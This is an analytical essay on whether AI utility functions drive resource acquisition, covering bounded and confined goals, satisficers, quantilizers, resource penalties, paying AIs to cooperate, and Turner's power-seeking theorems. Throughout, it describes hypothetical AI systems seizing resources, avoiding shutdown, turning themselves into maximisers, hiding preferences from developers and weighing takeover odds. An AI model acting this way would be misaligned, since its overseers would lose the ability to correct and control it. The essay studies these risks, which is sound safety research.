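The agent with u = r would accept a success probability of 10^−18, even though it would almost certainly end up with nothing, because its expected utility would be 100 if it gambled and 10 if it kept what it had. The agent with u = 1 − exp(−r) would refuse unless the chance of failure was below about 1 in 22,000. Both goals are hungry, and both agents would take the 10^20 units if nobody could stop them and they lost nothing by trying.

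An agent can also be bold without being hungry. With u = min(r, 20), the goal is satiable, but an agent that has 10 units will accept a 49% chance of losing everything to get the other 10. It is far bolder than the hungry agent with u = 1 − exp(−r).

Bounded utility offers only limited safety. An agent that is nearly satisfied has little to gain from a dangerous bid for more resources, but it holds back only because the bid might fail. Once it is strong enough to take the resources at almost no risk, it has no reason to hold back. The protection also depends on the agent already holding a good deal. With u = 1 − exp(−r), an agent that holds one unit will gamble it if the chance of success is above about 63%, while an agent that holds a tenth of a unit will accept a chance of less than 10%. The protection is therefore weak for a new system that controls almost nothing, because it has little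 to lose.

The remaining weakness is the scale on which utility levels off. The function u = 1 − exp(−r/10^19) has the same shape and ceiling and is only a few characters longer, but ten units are now a tiny fraction of what the agent needs to approach the ceiling. The threshold for the gamble falls to about 10^−18. To predict how cautious an agent will be, we need to know the scale of its utility function as well as whether it has a ceiling.

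### Goals confined to a room or a day

A goal can be satiable even if its utility function has no cap, because the region it concerns can hold only a limited amount. Suppose the function counts the one-gram steel paperclips in a particular storeroom at six o'clock this evening. A 50-cubic-metre room could hold at most about 390 million clips, even if steel filled it completely. Any steel beyond that would be useless. The deadline also removes any reason to start projects that take longer than a day, such as opening a mine.

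Limiting the goal only in space may not be enough. If the standard paperclip function covers only the storeroom but still counts every second that each clip lasts, the agent has a reason to secure energy, spare parts and guards for as long as it can. If the goal is limited only in time, so that the function counts every paperclip in the world at six o'clock, any factory the agent can take over by then will help, although it can't take over much in an afternoon.

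These limits add little to the length of a goal, because a room and a time are easy to specify to a machine whose model of the world already contains them. But they restrict only what the goal counts, not what the agent does. An agent with a goal about one storeroom could still steal a lorry full of clips from the other side of town.

### Goals about actions

The usual picture of a dangerous maximiser combines three features. The agent has no side constraints, which are rules it would keep even when breaking them would better serve its goal, such as letting people switch it off. Its scope is unlimited, so it works for the best outcome over the whole world and the distant future. It is also hungry, meaning that it can always use more resources to further its goal. Even an agent that cares only about a particular house can be hungry, because more power would make the house a little safer.

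People often support this picture with Omohundro's argument that advanced systems will maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, and add that all such maximisers have these three features. A critic can accept the first claim and still reject the conclusion, because some utility functions have none of the features. Utility can level off, and it can depend only on the state of a single room. It can also depend on the agent's own actions, which makes side constraints possible.

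Take a trading program. Let A be an agent that cares only about profit, and let a second agent maximise the following function of the history h and its next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if A would do a after h, and a is legal;

U(h, a) = 1 if A would do something illegal after h, and a is "make no trades";

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

If A would break the law on 3 of the year's 250 trading days, the second agent copies A on 247 days and makes no trades on the other 3. It gives up whatever A would have earned on those days, but it still maximises a utility function. Because that function can depend on the whole history, it can also include rules that require memory, such as never being the first to cheat a partner.

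The exploitation argument doesn't require preferences over the whole world either. Omohundro's traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it also refuses any trip back to a city it has already left. Starting in New York, it goes to Memphis and then to Chicago, where it stops. Its preferences are still circular, but nobody can keep it travelling until its fuel runs out.

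Preferences over actions do not automatically remove the demand for resources. If A would legally buy every power station in the country, so would its imitator. If the trading agent adds up U over an unlimited future, it will also break its rule once to get another hundred days of keeping it. This is the same problem that gave the twitching robot a reason to guard its plug. The agent avoids it by choosing each action by that action's score alone. MONA, a method for training reinforcement learning agents, similarly rewards the agent for the current step and for an overseer's opinion of the action, and leaves out any later rewards the action might bring.

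These functions can be long or short. Defining "legal" from scratch would take an enormous program, but the definition is much shorter if the agent's model already contains the concept. The rule "place no more than ten orders a day" is short either way.

Those who defend action-based goals concede that people could still build the dangerous kind of maximiser. Developers can often judge an outcome more easily than they can judge whether an action was acceptable. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could get the constrained trader by first training the unconstrained one, A, and then training a second system to imitate A except where A breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost, because it takes two training runs, and it would come too late if A could do serious harm before anyone copied it. A company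 that believed it was in a race might decide not to pay for the second run. These reasons to worry about what developers will choose do not depend on the exploitation argument.

### Restricted action spaces

An agent's designers can also limit the actions it considers. An ordinary chess program picks the strongest move it can find, but it considers only legal moves. It will not break into its opponent's computer, or even try to distract the opponent with insults, because neither is among its options.

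Omohundro's chess robot and an ordinary chess program can have the same utility function, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. More computing power would help both win, so the goal is hungry in both cases. Only the robot can act to gain or keep computing power, because its possible actions include buying hardware and stopping the person who wants to unplug it. A hungry goal therefore leads to resource-seeking only if the agent's options include ways to get resources.

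The same applies to many ordinary uses of utility functions. A charity might score fifty projects by the good it expects from each and fund the highest-scoring one. The charity is maximising expected utility over fifty options, and no step in the procedure lets it look for more money.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes leading arguments for the difficulty of alignment as relying on the claim that it is hard to identify useful goals for which power would have no value. The chess program shows that a system can be useful and superhuman at a task without being able to seek power, at least where designers can list every action the task requires. It doesn't refute the claim about goals, though, because power would still help it win.

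The restriction can fail if the program affects more than its designers had in mind. Suppose a chess program learns which branches of the game to explore first, and one search order happens to use so much memory that the operating system shuts down other programs. This frees processing time and improves the program's play, so the learning process favours that order. The program still chooses only legal moves, but it gains resources through a side effect of its search. This is a thought experiment, and whether it could happen depends on software details that a general argument about maximisers would not cover.

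A restriction on the form of actions is also weak when those actions can have almost any effect. An assistant that can only write text is much less limited than a program that can only make chess moves if others act on what the assistant writes, because text includes computer code, orders for goods and requests to people.

### Whether someone has to put the drive in

So far, the demand for resources has come from the goal and the available options, without any instruction to gather resources. Not everyone accepts that this can happen. Commenters debated this under Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows but doesn't care*, which argues that an AI could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and still not act on them, because nothing in its utility function refers to those wishes. Bensinger's main opponent was Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu.

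Kruel considered the drives that a dangerous AI is supposed to have, including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He thought that each was vague, unlike the exact definition of a win at chess, and that programmers would have to specify it before a machine could pursue it. He therefore saw the drives as additional complexity that nobody should simply assume. He thought it very unlikely that people would manage to specify all of this and yet fail to make the machine do what they had built it for. He compared the scenario to a self-driving car that is perfect at not destroying itself in a crash but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

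Bensinger replied that a simple hypothesis can imply a more complex phenomenon. He also thought that few goals would require great reasoning ability without also requiring many material resources. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has to program a paperclip maximiser to become more intelligent. If some of its actions improve its model of the world, and a better model leads to more paperclips, it will take those actions more often. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib applies the same reasoning to people. A living person is made of atoms that could have become paperclips, so leaving that person alive has an opportunity cost for the maximiser, even though it hates no one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also attribute the danger to the side effects of pursuing harmless goals.

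The machine with the wire press, described earlier, shows why Bensinger is right about this kind of system. It built a second press although nobody had given it a drive to acquire presses. For a planner with a hungry goal and many possible actions, a *limit* on its demand takes extra bits to specify, whether it is a cap, a deadline or a rule about actions.

Kruel also wrote that to overpower humanity, a machine would have to care about having accurate beliefs and making plans that nobody discovers, and he asked why it would be any harder to make the machine care about doing what people mean. Accurate beliefs are a means to almost any goal, so a planner has a reason to seek them whatever its utility function rewards. But doing what people mean helps with only some goals, and only while people can reward or punish the machine, so anyone who wants the machine to do it reliably has to make it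 part of the goal.

A commenter under Bensinger's essay illustrated this with a program that moves a tennis racket. The program is supposed to hit the ball back, but always avoids it. It must be calculating the ball's path correctly to avoid it so reliably. Someone inserted an instruction wrongly, and improving the program's physics calculations would not correct that mistake.

Kruel's objection is much stronger for systems that do not plan over a wide range of actions. Someone who wanted an ordinary chess program to acquire money would have to add actions for doing so and a complex model of banks, prices and people, none of which follows from the goal of winning at chess. Kruel was right that the ability to gather resources has to be supplied, but he mistakenly placed this complexity in the utility function, when most of it belongs to the machine's model of the world and its planning methods.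 A developer who builds a general-purpose system will supply much of that anyway, because the system needs it for ordinary work.

A more recent essay, *The Resource Frame*, makes the related argument that drives like those of organisms do not emerge by default in trained AI. Organisms have to keep themselves alive because death ends their contribution to evolution. Training adjusts an AI system's parameters to make it better at tasks such as predicting text and following instructions, and the system's own survival is not part of that objective. This is a good reason not to expect an AI system to value its survival or its resources for their own sake, as animals do, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would seek resources as a means to something else. If a system trains on long tasks and does better on them when it first obtains more money or computing power, training will favour getting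 them, even though neither is part of the objective.

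## Whether a limited goal keeps its demand limited

In theory, the goal of making one gram of diamond can be fully satisfied, because a second gram adds no utility. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this would limit what a powerful system takes. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Probably not" to the question *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* and give several reasons. The system may never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps using resources to become surer. It may use more to protect the result until the end of time. And if it has many preferences, one that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make the whole set insatiable.

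The arguments from certainty and defence concern only the demand for resources, and they apply to goals of any description length. The argument from many preferences also concerns description length, but it implies that complex goals are more likely to be hungry than simple ones.

### A million paperclips and the last doubt

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. He argued that it might not stop after making them, even though the task takes very little steel. The machine could always give some probability to having miscounted or to having false memories of making the clips, so further checking would always have a slightly higher expected utility than halting. It would keep building computers and sensors endlessly.

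Some numbers show how strong this incentive is. Let utility be 1 if exactly one million clips exist and 0 otherwise, so that expected utility is simply the probability of success. After an ordinary count, the machine puts that probability at 1 − 10^−6. A vast new installation for finding and correcting mistakes would raise it to 1 − 10^−9. The gain is

(1 − 10^−9) − (1 − 10^−6) = 10^−6 − 10^−9 ≈ 10^−6.

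Even perfect certainty would add no more than 10^−6. If getting the installation carries a risk above 10^−6 of ruining the clips, the machine does better to stop. Suppose it would have to seize a steelworks, and there is one chance in 10,000 that people would respond by destroying the machine and its clips. Its expected loss would be about a hundred times the most it could gain. Stopping would also be better if getting the installation reduced utility by more than 10^−6. Each further step is also worth less, since going from 1 − 10^−9 to 1 − 10^−12 adds only about 10^−9.

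The utility function rewards clips, not confidence in the count, so a check has value only if it might find a mistake that the machine can correct. A recount with the same camera and software will repeat any error they cause. Building bigger computers also wouldn't do much to resolve the worry about false memories, because the machine might have false memories of building those too. If the instruction had been "at least one million", the machine could guard against a miscount with little extra effort by making a few thousand spares.

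A deadline removes the incentive once it has passed. If the utility function depends only on whether a million clips exist at noon today, nothing the machine does after noon can change its value. A goal of making the clips "as soon as possible" may leave some incentive, because a machine that found a mistake next year might still gain some utility by correcting it.

The certainty argument holds again when a machine is so powerful that it can take resources with almost no effort or risk. If seizing the steelworks has only a 10^−12 chance of going wrong, and the machine's utility depends only on the clips, then a gain of 10^−6 is a million times larger than the expected loss. The gain is tiny, but an expected utility maximiser acts on any advantage, however small.

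Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a theorem about this situation. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and a "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and brings in more, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them. If the agent's utility doesn't depend on the region's state, and it has enough spare resources to start, adding a cheap lunch to its other plans never lowers its utility. The extra resources raise its utility if they make a better plan possible, such as a better check on the paperclips. But the agent is assumed to know exactly what each action will do, so it faces none of the risk that would hold back a weaker machine.

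### The red car

A goal may also require a result to last. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They think it could still find ways to use extra energy, first to make sure the car was red and then to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They write that if an AI wanted to protect anything until the end of time, it would prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

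The value of defending the car depends on how long it has to stay red. Suppose each year there is a small probability h that somebody repaints it. Let utility be 1 if the car stays red for T years and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is about exp(−hT). The table shows how much the machine gains from defences that reduce h from one in a million to one in a billion.

| How long the car must stay red | Expected utility without defences | Expected utility with defences | Gain |
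|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.99999 | 0.99999999 | 0.00001 |
| A million years | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| A billion years | Almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The incentive to build defences is about as weak as the incentive to recount the paperclips under the ten-year goal, but under the million-year goal it is so strong that the machine would accept a serious risk of failure to build them. If utility were the number of years that the car stays red, the expected total would be about 1/h years, and halving h would double it. Such a goal has no ceiling and is as hungry as the standard paperclip function.

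The defence argument therefore works well for goals that last forever but poorly for goals that end soon, even though descriptions of the two kinds are about equally long.

Defences can also attract the danger they are meant to prevent. An old car may be safer in a locked garage than surrounded by a private army, because the army would draw attention to it. A machine would have to weigh this risk only while people could still defeat it.

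### One insatiable preference among many

Few people expect a real AI system to care only about a car. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have many strange preferences, and they use human desires to explain why that would make it harder to satisfy. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile oxygen. Their desires for wealth, praise or a better world are harder to satisfy. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world has an insatiable set of preferences, even though the desire for oxygen is satiable.

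In symbols, let the system's utility be a weighted sum of n preferences,

U(r) = w_1·u_1(r) + w_2·u_2(r) + … + w_n·u_n(r),

where r is the amount of resources and all the weights are positive. If one term keeps rising as r grows and no term falls, the sum keeps rising too. Suppose that each preference independently has a 5% chance of being insatiable. The chance that at least one of them is insatiable is 1 − 0.95^n, which gives 5% for one preference, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

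The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a figure. But if this reasoning is sound, complexity makes hunger more likely. A person who rejects premise 2 because training seems likely to produce long and complicated goals therefore cannot conclude that those goals will be modest.

The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that the preferences are independent. Preferences that come from the same training process may all be satiable or all be insatiable for the same reason. Suppose that half of all training methods give each preference a 0.1% chance of being insatiable and the other half give each a 9.9% chance. The average is still 5%. But a system with fifty preferences has about a 5% chance of being hungry under the first kind of method and a 99.5% chance under the second, so the overall chance is 52% instead of 92%. If the fifty preferences were always either all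 satiable or all insatiable, the chance would stay at 5%.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". If that preference controlled even a millionth of the universe, people might live very well. They reply that the AI's other preferences would change and distort this one, because preferences are "not all independent". By their own reasoning, other preferences might also restrain an insatiable one.

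The two cases differ, though, because a distorted appetite for matter is probably still an appetite for matter, whereas a distorted concern for people could lead to something people would hate. One of their examples is an AI that counts all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. This difference favours Yudkowsky and Soares, but it depends on a judgement about how preferences interact, which we cannot make by multiplying probabilities.

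The weights matter as well. Suppose the insatiable preference has a weight of one in a million and its own utility is bounded between 0 and 1. The whole universe could then add at most 10^−6 to the total, as in the paperclip example, and a small risk to the other preferences would outweigh that gain. A small weight limits demand much less if the preference's utility has no upper bound. If that utility equals the number of tonnes of matter the system holds, 10^20 tonnes still contribute 10^14 after weighting, which far outweighs everything else.

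The argument also assumes that no term falls as resources grow. A term for leaving forests alone, for example, falls as the system cuts them down. If each of fifty preferences has a 5% chance of being opposed to taking resources, the same calculation gives a 92% chance that at least one is. A system with many preferences is therefore more likely to have some that favour taking resources and some that oppose it, and its demand depends on which are stronger when it considers taking a little more.

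People's fondness for animals has only sometimes protected them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people care about chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. But *But why would the AI kill us?* observes that plenty of horses are still alive after they stopped being economically useful, because some people enjoy having them around. For an AI to spare people out of fondness, it would have to value them more than whatever else it could make from the same matter.

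Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria if a genie could grant wishes and warn of every side effect. The question suggests that many people have large wishes and would pursue them if doing so were not so hard. But wiping out malaria is a satiable goal, since nothing is left to do after the last case. The example supports the claim that people want a great deal once action becomes easy, and leaves open whether what they want has a limit.

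### Agents that settle for enough

*Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists as an open question how to ask an AI for ten paperclips without causing it to devote the universe to slightly improving the odds of getting them. An obvious answer is to build a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough option instead of the best one.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong defined a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten. It doesn't need to make more paperclips or keep counting the ones it has.

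Armstrong then argued that such an agent would have an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Unless others punish maximisers for being what they are,

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists),

because the maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes does not. If the satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target, and rewriting itself is simple, it can rewrite itself and let the new maximiser carry out the plan. He concluded that we should assume satisficers to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their programmers have ruled out every version of this trick.

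A commenter gave an example in which the agent has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, so its expected utility would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

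Others replied that Sally could choose a complete strategy at the start, including the refusal, without changing her code. They are right, but this offers little reassurance, because she would still behave as a maximiser.

Another objection is that Armstrong's conclusion depends on how he defines a satisficer. His agent's utility function keeps rising above 9, and a separate rule determines when the agent is content. A gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of 10 clips, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, although it would almost certainly get nothing. An agent that maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9) would much rather have nine clips for certain. Armstrong agreed that this second kind of agent does not turn into a maximiser, but only because it already is one, with a cap on its utility. The certainty argument then applies to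 it directly.

His inequality shows that a maximiser would get at least as much utility, but a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to seek the extra. Becoming a maximiser is one of many acceptable options. The real weakness of satisficing is that it provides no rule for choosing among them, so it doesn't exclude dangerous ones, such as building a separate machine that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer has met its target.

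One possible rule is to take whichever acceptable option requires the least effort. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that this would not be safe either. A very lazy person would create a hard-working servant if that were easy, and a lazy superintelligence might find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job itself. This depends on the job. Bending ten pieces of wire is easier than designing a new mind, but a machine that has to cure cancer might well find it easier to build the helper.

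Developers could also penalise a system during training whenever it does too much. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would be a superficial patch. They claim that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push it a little, and build nothing else that pushes harder". They consider this the deeper reason behind their argument from many preferences, which they describe as a simplification. The claim concerns how briefly the planning procedure can be described, rather than the goal. They present it as a lesson from research so far and cite no experiment that tests it. A cap on utility takes only a few bits to state, but a ban on building more ambitious helpers is much harder to specify, so their claim is more plausible for the ban than for the cap.

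*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* replaces the minimum with a target. In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to the target, so overshooting counts as failure. Becoming a paperclip maximiser would no longer satisfy an agent with a target of nine clips. However, a 10% chance of 90 clips and a 90% chance of none also has an expected value of nine, so the designers also need to control the spread of outcomes.

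### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, which does not require the goal to be modest at all. Her agent, the quantilizer, uses two ingredients. One is an ordinary utility function. The other is a base distribution γ, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human worker, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. Ignoring actions that fall exactly on the boundary, its probability of taking action a is

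Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest utility M for which the probability of doing better than M, under the base distribution, is at most q. With q = 1 the agent imitates the worker exactly, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the worker might conceivably take.

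The safety guarantee follows directly from the definition. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which is never negative and which the designers may have no idea how to write down. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The abstract of Taylor's paper, in MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and that only the most profitable one causes a crash. The maximiser would certainly choose that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it has a 1% chance of causing a crash, compared with 0.1% for the human trader. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to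 picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but someone who searches as hard as possible for a particular feature could end up with a bad one.

The same bound applies to taking resources. If one in ten million of a human worker's plans would involve seizing a power station, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such plans at most once in 100,000. The bound does not depend on the utility function's description length, and it holds even for u = r, the hungriest of the functions considered earlier.

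Keeping the bound useful limits what the system can achieve. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a human researcher might propose would cure a certain disease. To have a good chance of finding such a plan, the quantilizer needs a q of about 10^−9. The bound then puts no useful limit on the risk of any disaster that the researcher would cause more often than once in a billion plans.

Long sequences of decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a quantilizer makes 100 choices in a row with q = 0.1, each action becomes at most ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of actions may become 10^100 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, in which each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. Its algorithm is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation. It generalises an earlier method for repeated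 decisions, which assumed that the harms from separate decisions were independent. A plan to take power could easily violate that assumption, because it might consist of purchases and messages that are harmless individually.

The method also needs a base distribution that is safe enough to start from, and developers would have to get a trained system to follow the rule.

### Charging for resources

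Designers could leave the agent as a maximiser and subtract a charge for what it uses. For the machine with a million paperclips, let the function be

U = P(success) − λr,

where r is now the steel used for checking, in tonnes, and λ is 10^−9. Removing the last doubt is worth at most 10^−6, so the machine will spend no more than 1,000 tonnes on it. The charge works even if the machine is too strong to fear anyone, which is exactly where the certainty argument is otherwise strongest.

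A penalty with a fixed rate does not work for every goal. If utility is r before the penalty and (1 − λ)r after it, the machine does best by making r as large as possible when λ is below 1 and by keeping r at zero when λ is above 1. The designers would need a penalty whose rate rises with r. With U = r − λr², for example, utility is highest at r = 1/(2λ), so the machine has a reason to stop there.

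Deciding which resources to count is harder than choosing the formula. If the penalty covers only resources the machine uses, the machine can build a helper that uses them instead. If it covers everything anyone uses as a result of the machine's actions, it penalises the machine for developing a successful medicine, because patients who survive go on eating and heating their homes. Profit is another obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to avoid training that discourages persistence, because persistent agents make money.

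### Paying a system to hold back

Developers might also give a system some of what it wants, so that it has less reason to take it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have, and then paying them for their work. A system that turned out to have the wrong goals would risk losing its wage if it tried to take more.

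Its main example is an AI with the bounded utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. The AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also believes that there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

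and the smallest whole-dollar offer that satisfies this is $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day. An AI whose utility rose in a straight line with resources would demand about half the universe.

Training can also make a system too cautious. It might then prefer stealing $10 with 99% certainty to earning a larger sum that people will pay only 51% of the time. The deal also fails once the AI considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment, so it offers no protection against a system that is almost sure to win.

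Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from preferences that take little to satisfy. An AI might want a grader to give its work a high score without caring whether the score affects anything else. If developers refuse, they needlessly turn a potentially cooperative system into an opponent. The essay compares the preference to hunger, which makes people dangerous only if they have to steal to eat. It proposes that developers meet such preferences as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control.

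To find out how much is enough, the developers take a typical task and offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome, such as no payment. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. Once the AI is in use, they pay that amount every time it appears to have cooperated, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If all its unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, the AI should attempt a takeover only if it puts its chance of success above 0.99 times the probability that developers will keep paying. An AI that is 90% sure of being paid would need to put its chance of success above 89%.

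The developers have to find out what the AI wants, and it may not tell them. It might doubt that they will provide it, or expect them to disapprove. In the essay's test of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood Research also warns that a satisfied system might work less hard, and that further training to restore its effort could make it want more than the developers can easily give.

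The drawback most relevant to hungry goals is that satisfying an AI's undemanding preferences may leave its more ambitious ones to guide its behaviour. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% undemanding and 10% ambitious and contrary to its developers' aims. Once the developers have satisfied the undemanding motives, the ambitious ones determine what the AI does with its remaining freedom, although it could still lose what the developers give it if anyone catches it. Governments face a similar problem when they feed citizens who oppose them, because people who no longer have to search for food have more time to organise a revolt.

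To rule this out, developers would have to show that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences can be satisfied with few resources, which could be difficult if it has many. If each system had fifty independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, only about 8% of systems would have no insatiable preferences. The proposal can still work if the AI has some ambitious preferences, as long as they are weak compared with its fear of losing the payment. Redwood Research does not expect that to hold for AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could take control with little risk of losing anything.

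## How many possible goals favour gaining resources

A few examples of hungry or modest goals can't show whether most simple goals are hungry. Since 2015 several researchers have tried to prove theorems about goals in general. These theorems are mostly about options and power, with resources as one source of both, and they rarely consider description length.

### What holds for every goal

One result requires no counting. Let A be the set of outcomes an agent can already bring about, and let B be the outcomes that some extra resource would add. For any utility function u,

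max of u over A and B together ≥ max of u over A,

because the agent can ignore B. This is as true of a utility function ten bits long as of one that fills a library.

However, the inequality permits a tie. An agent that wants one gram of diamond and already has it gains nothing from B. The inequality also assumes that everything in A stays available without any sacrifice, but acquiring a resource usually takes time or involves risk, and other people may react. If a seller raises the price after learning that a buyer is rich, the buyer can no longer buy cheaply.

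Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "cheap lunches" to show how an agent can have reason to take resources from places its goal does not concern. Suppose an agent that cares only about the Earth has 100 units of resources and needs 90 now. If it sends the spare 10 to dig up the Moon and gets 15 back, it gains 5 units to use on Earth later.

The theorem covers any goal that is indifferent to some region of the universe, but it doesn't establish how many goals are. A simple goal can depend on every region, even though a short utility function has little room to list them. For example, "keep everything as it is" is short, but it gives the state of every region a value.

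### Turner's theorem about options

Alexander Turner and four colleagues counted options instead of resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they revised for publication in 2021, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the exact definition. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

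Here V(s) is the total reward an agent starting in s can collect if it acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

For example, suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door opens on a corridor that leads to one room, A. The right door opens on a hall that leads to three rooms, B, C and D. The robot stays forever in the room it enters, and only the rooms have any value. If we draw each room's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of the corridor is 1/2, the average value of room A. The power of the hall is 3/4, the average value of the best of its three rooms. All four rooms are equally likely to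 be the best, so a patient robot chooses the right door with probability 3/4.

The theorem applies whenever one choice contains a copy of another. If we swap the labels "corridor" and "hall", and also "A" and "B", every route on the left becomes a route on the right, and the right has two rooms left over. If the robot also cannot reach either side any other way, then for most reward functions the choice with more options is at least as likely to be optimal.

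In the theorem, "most" means that, whatever values we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the right door as favour the left. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 9, 5, 2 and 1 to the four rooms, and 18 of them put the 9 behind the right door. The same definition applies to beliefs about the robot's goal. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the robot's favourite room is A, which is behind the left door. The observer should expect the robot to go left, even though three of the four ways to rearrange that belief put the 90% on a room behind the right door.

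A shut-down agent is like a robot in room A, since it has nowhere else to go. Turner and his colleagues therefore concluded that, for most reward functions, optimal agents that care equally about all future times would avoid shutdown where they can. They only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is his judgement and does not follow from the theorem alone.

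Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, and they cannot observe everything around them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that a decision procedure be "retargetable". This means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that sends the robot left corresponds to three settings of its own that send it right, at least three-quarters of those settings send it right. Turner reports a lower bound of this kind on the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking, and the bound rises with the amount of power at stake. Turner has since argued that treating reward functions as goals is a mistake, because in training they mainly determine how a system's parameters change.

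### When the count changes

Most goals can favour giving up power when the theorem's conditions fail. One example is a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which is in a scrapyard. A car can stay in any space for ever or drive on, but it can never go back. If the values of the spaces are independent and uniform, the first space has the most power, because the car can still reach all five from there. But it is the best place to stop for only 20% of goals, so the other 80% favour driving on and giving up some power. The scrapyard is also the best place to stop for only 20% of goals, so an agent may still be unlikely to choose its own destruction. The theorem does not apply to the choice between staying and driving on, because a car that stays can still reach every later space.

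Power is useful for most goals because an agent can later give some of it up for what it wants, as it does when it spends money. Similarly, a paperclip maker eventually has to turn wire into clips, even though wire can become more things than a clip can.

The count also depends on what a goal ranks. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or continue, and continuing involves nine further choices, each with two visible results. Switching off produces one sequence of observations, a blank screen, while continuing can produce any of 2^9 = 512. If we draw a utility independently for each sequence, switching off is best with probability 1/513.

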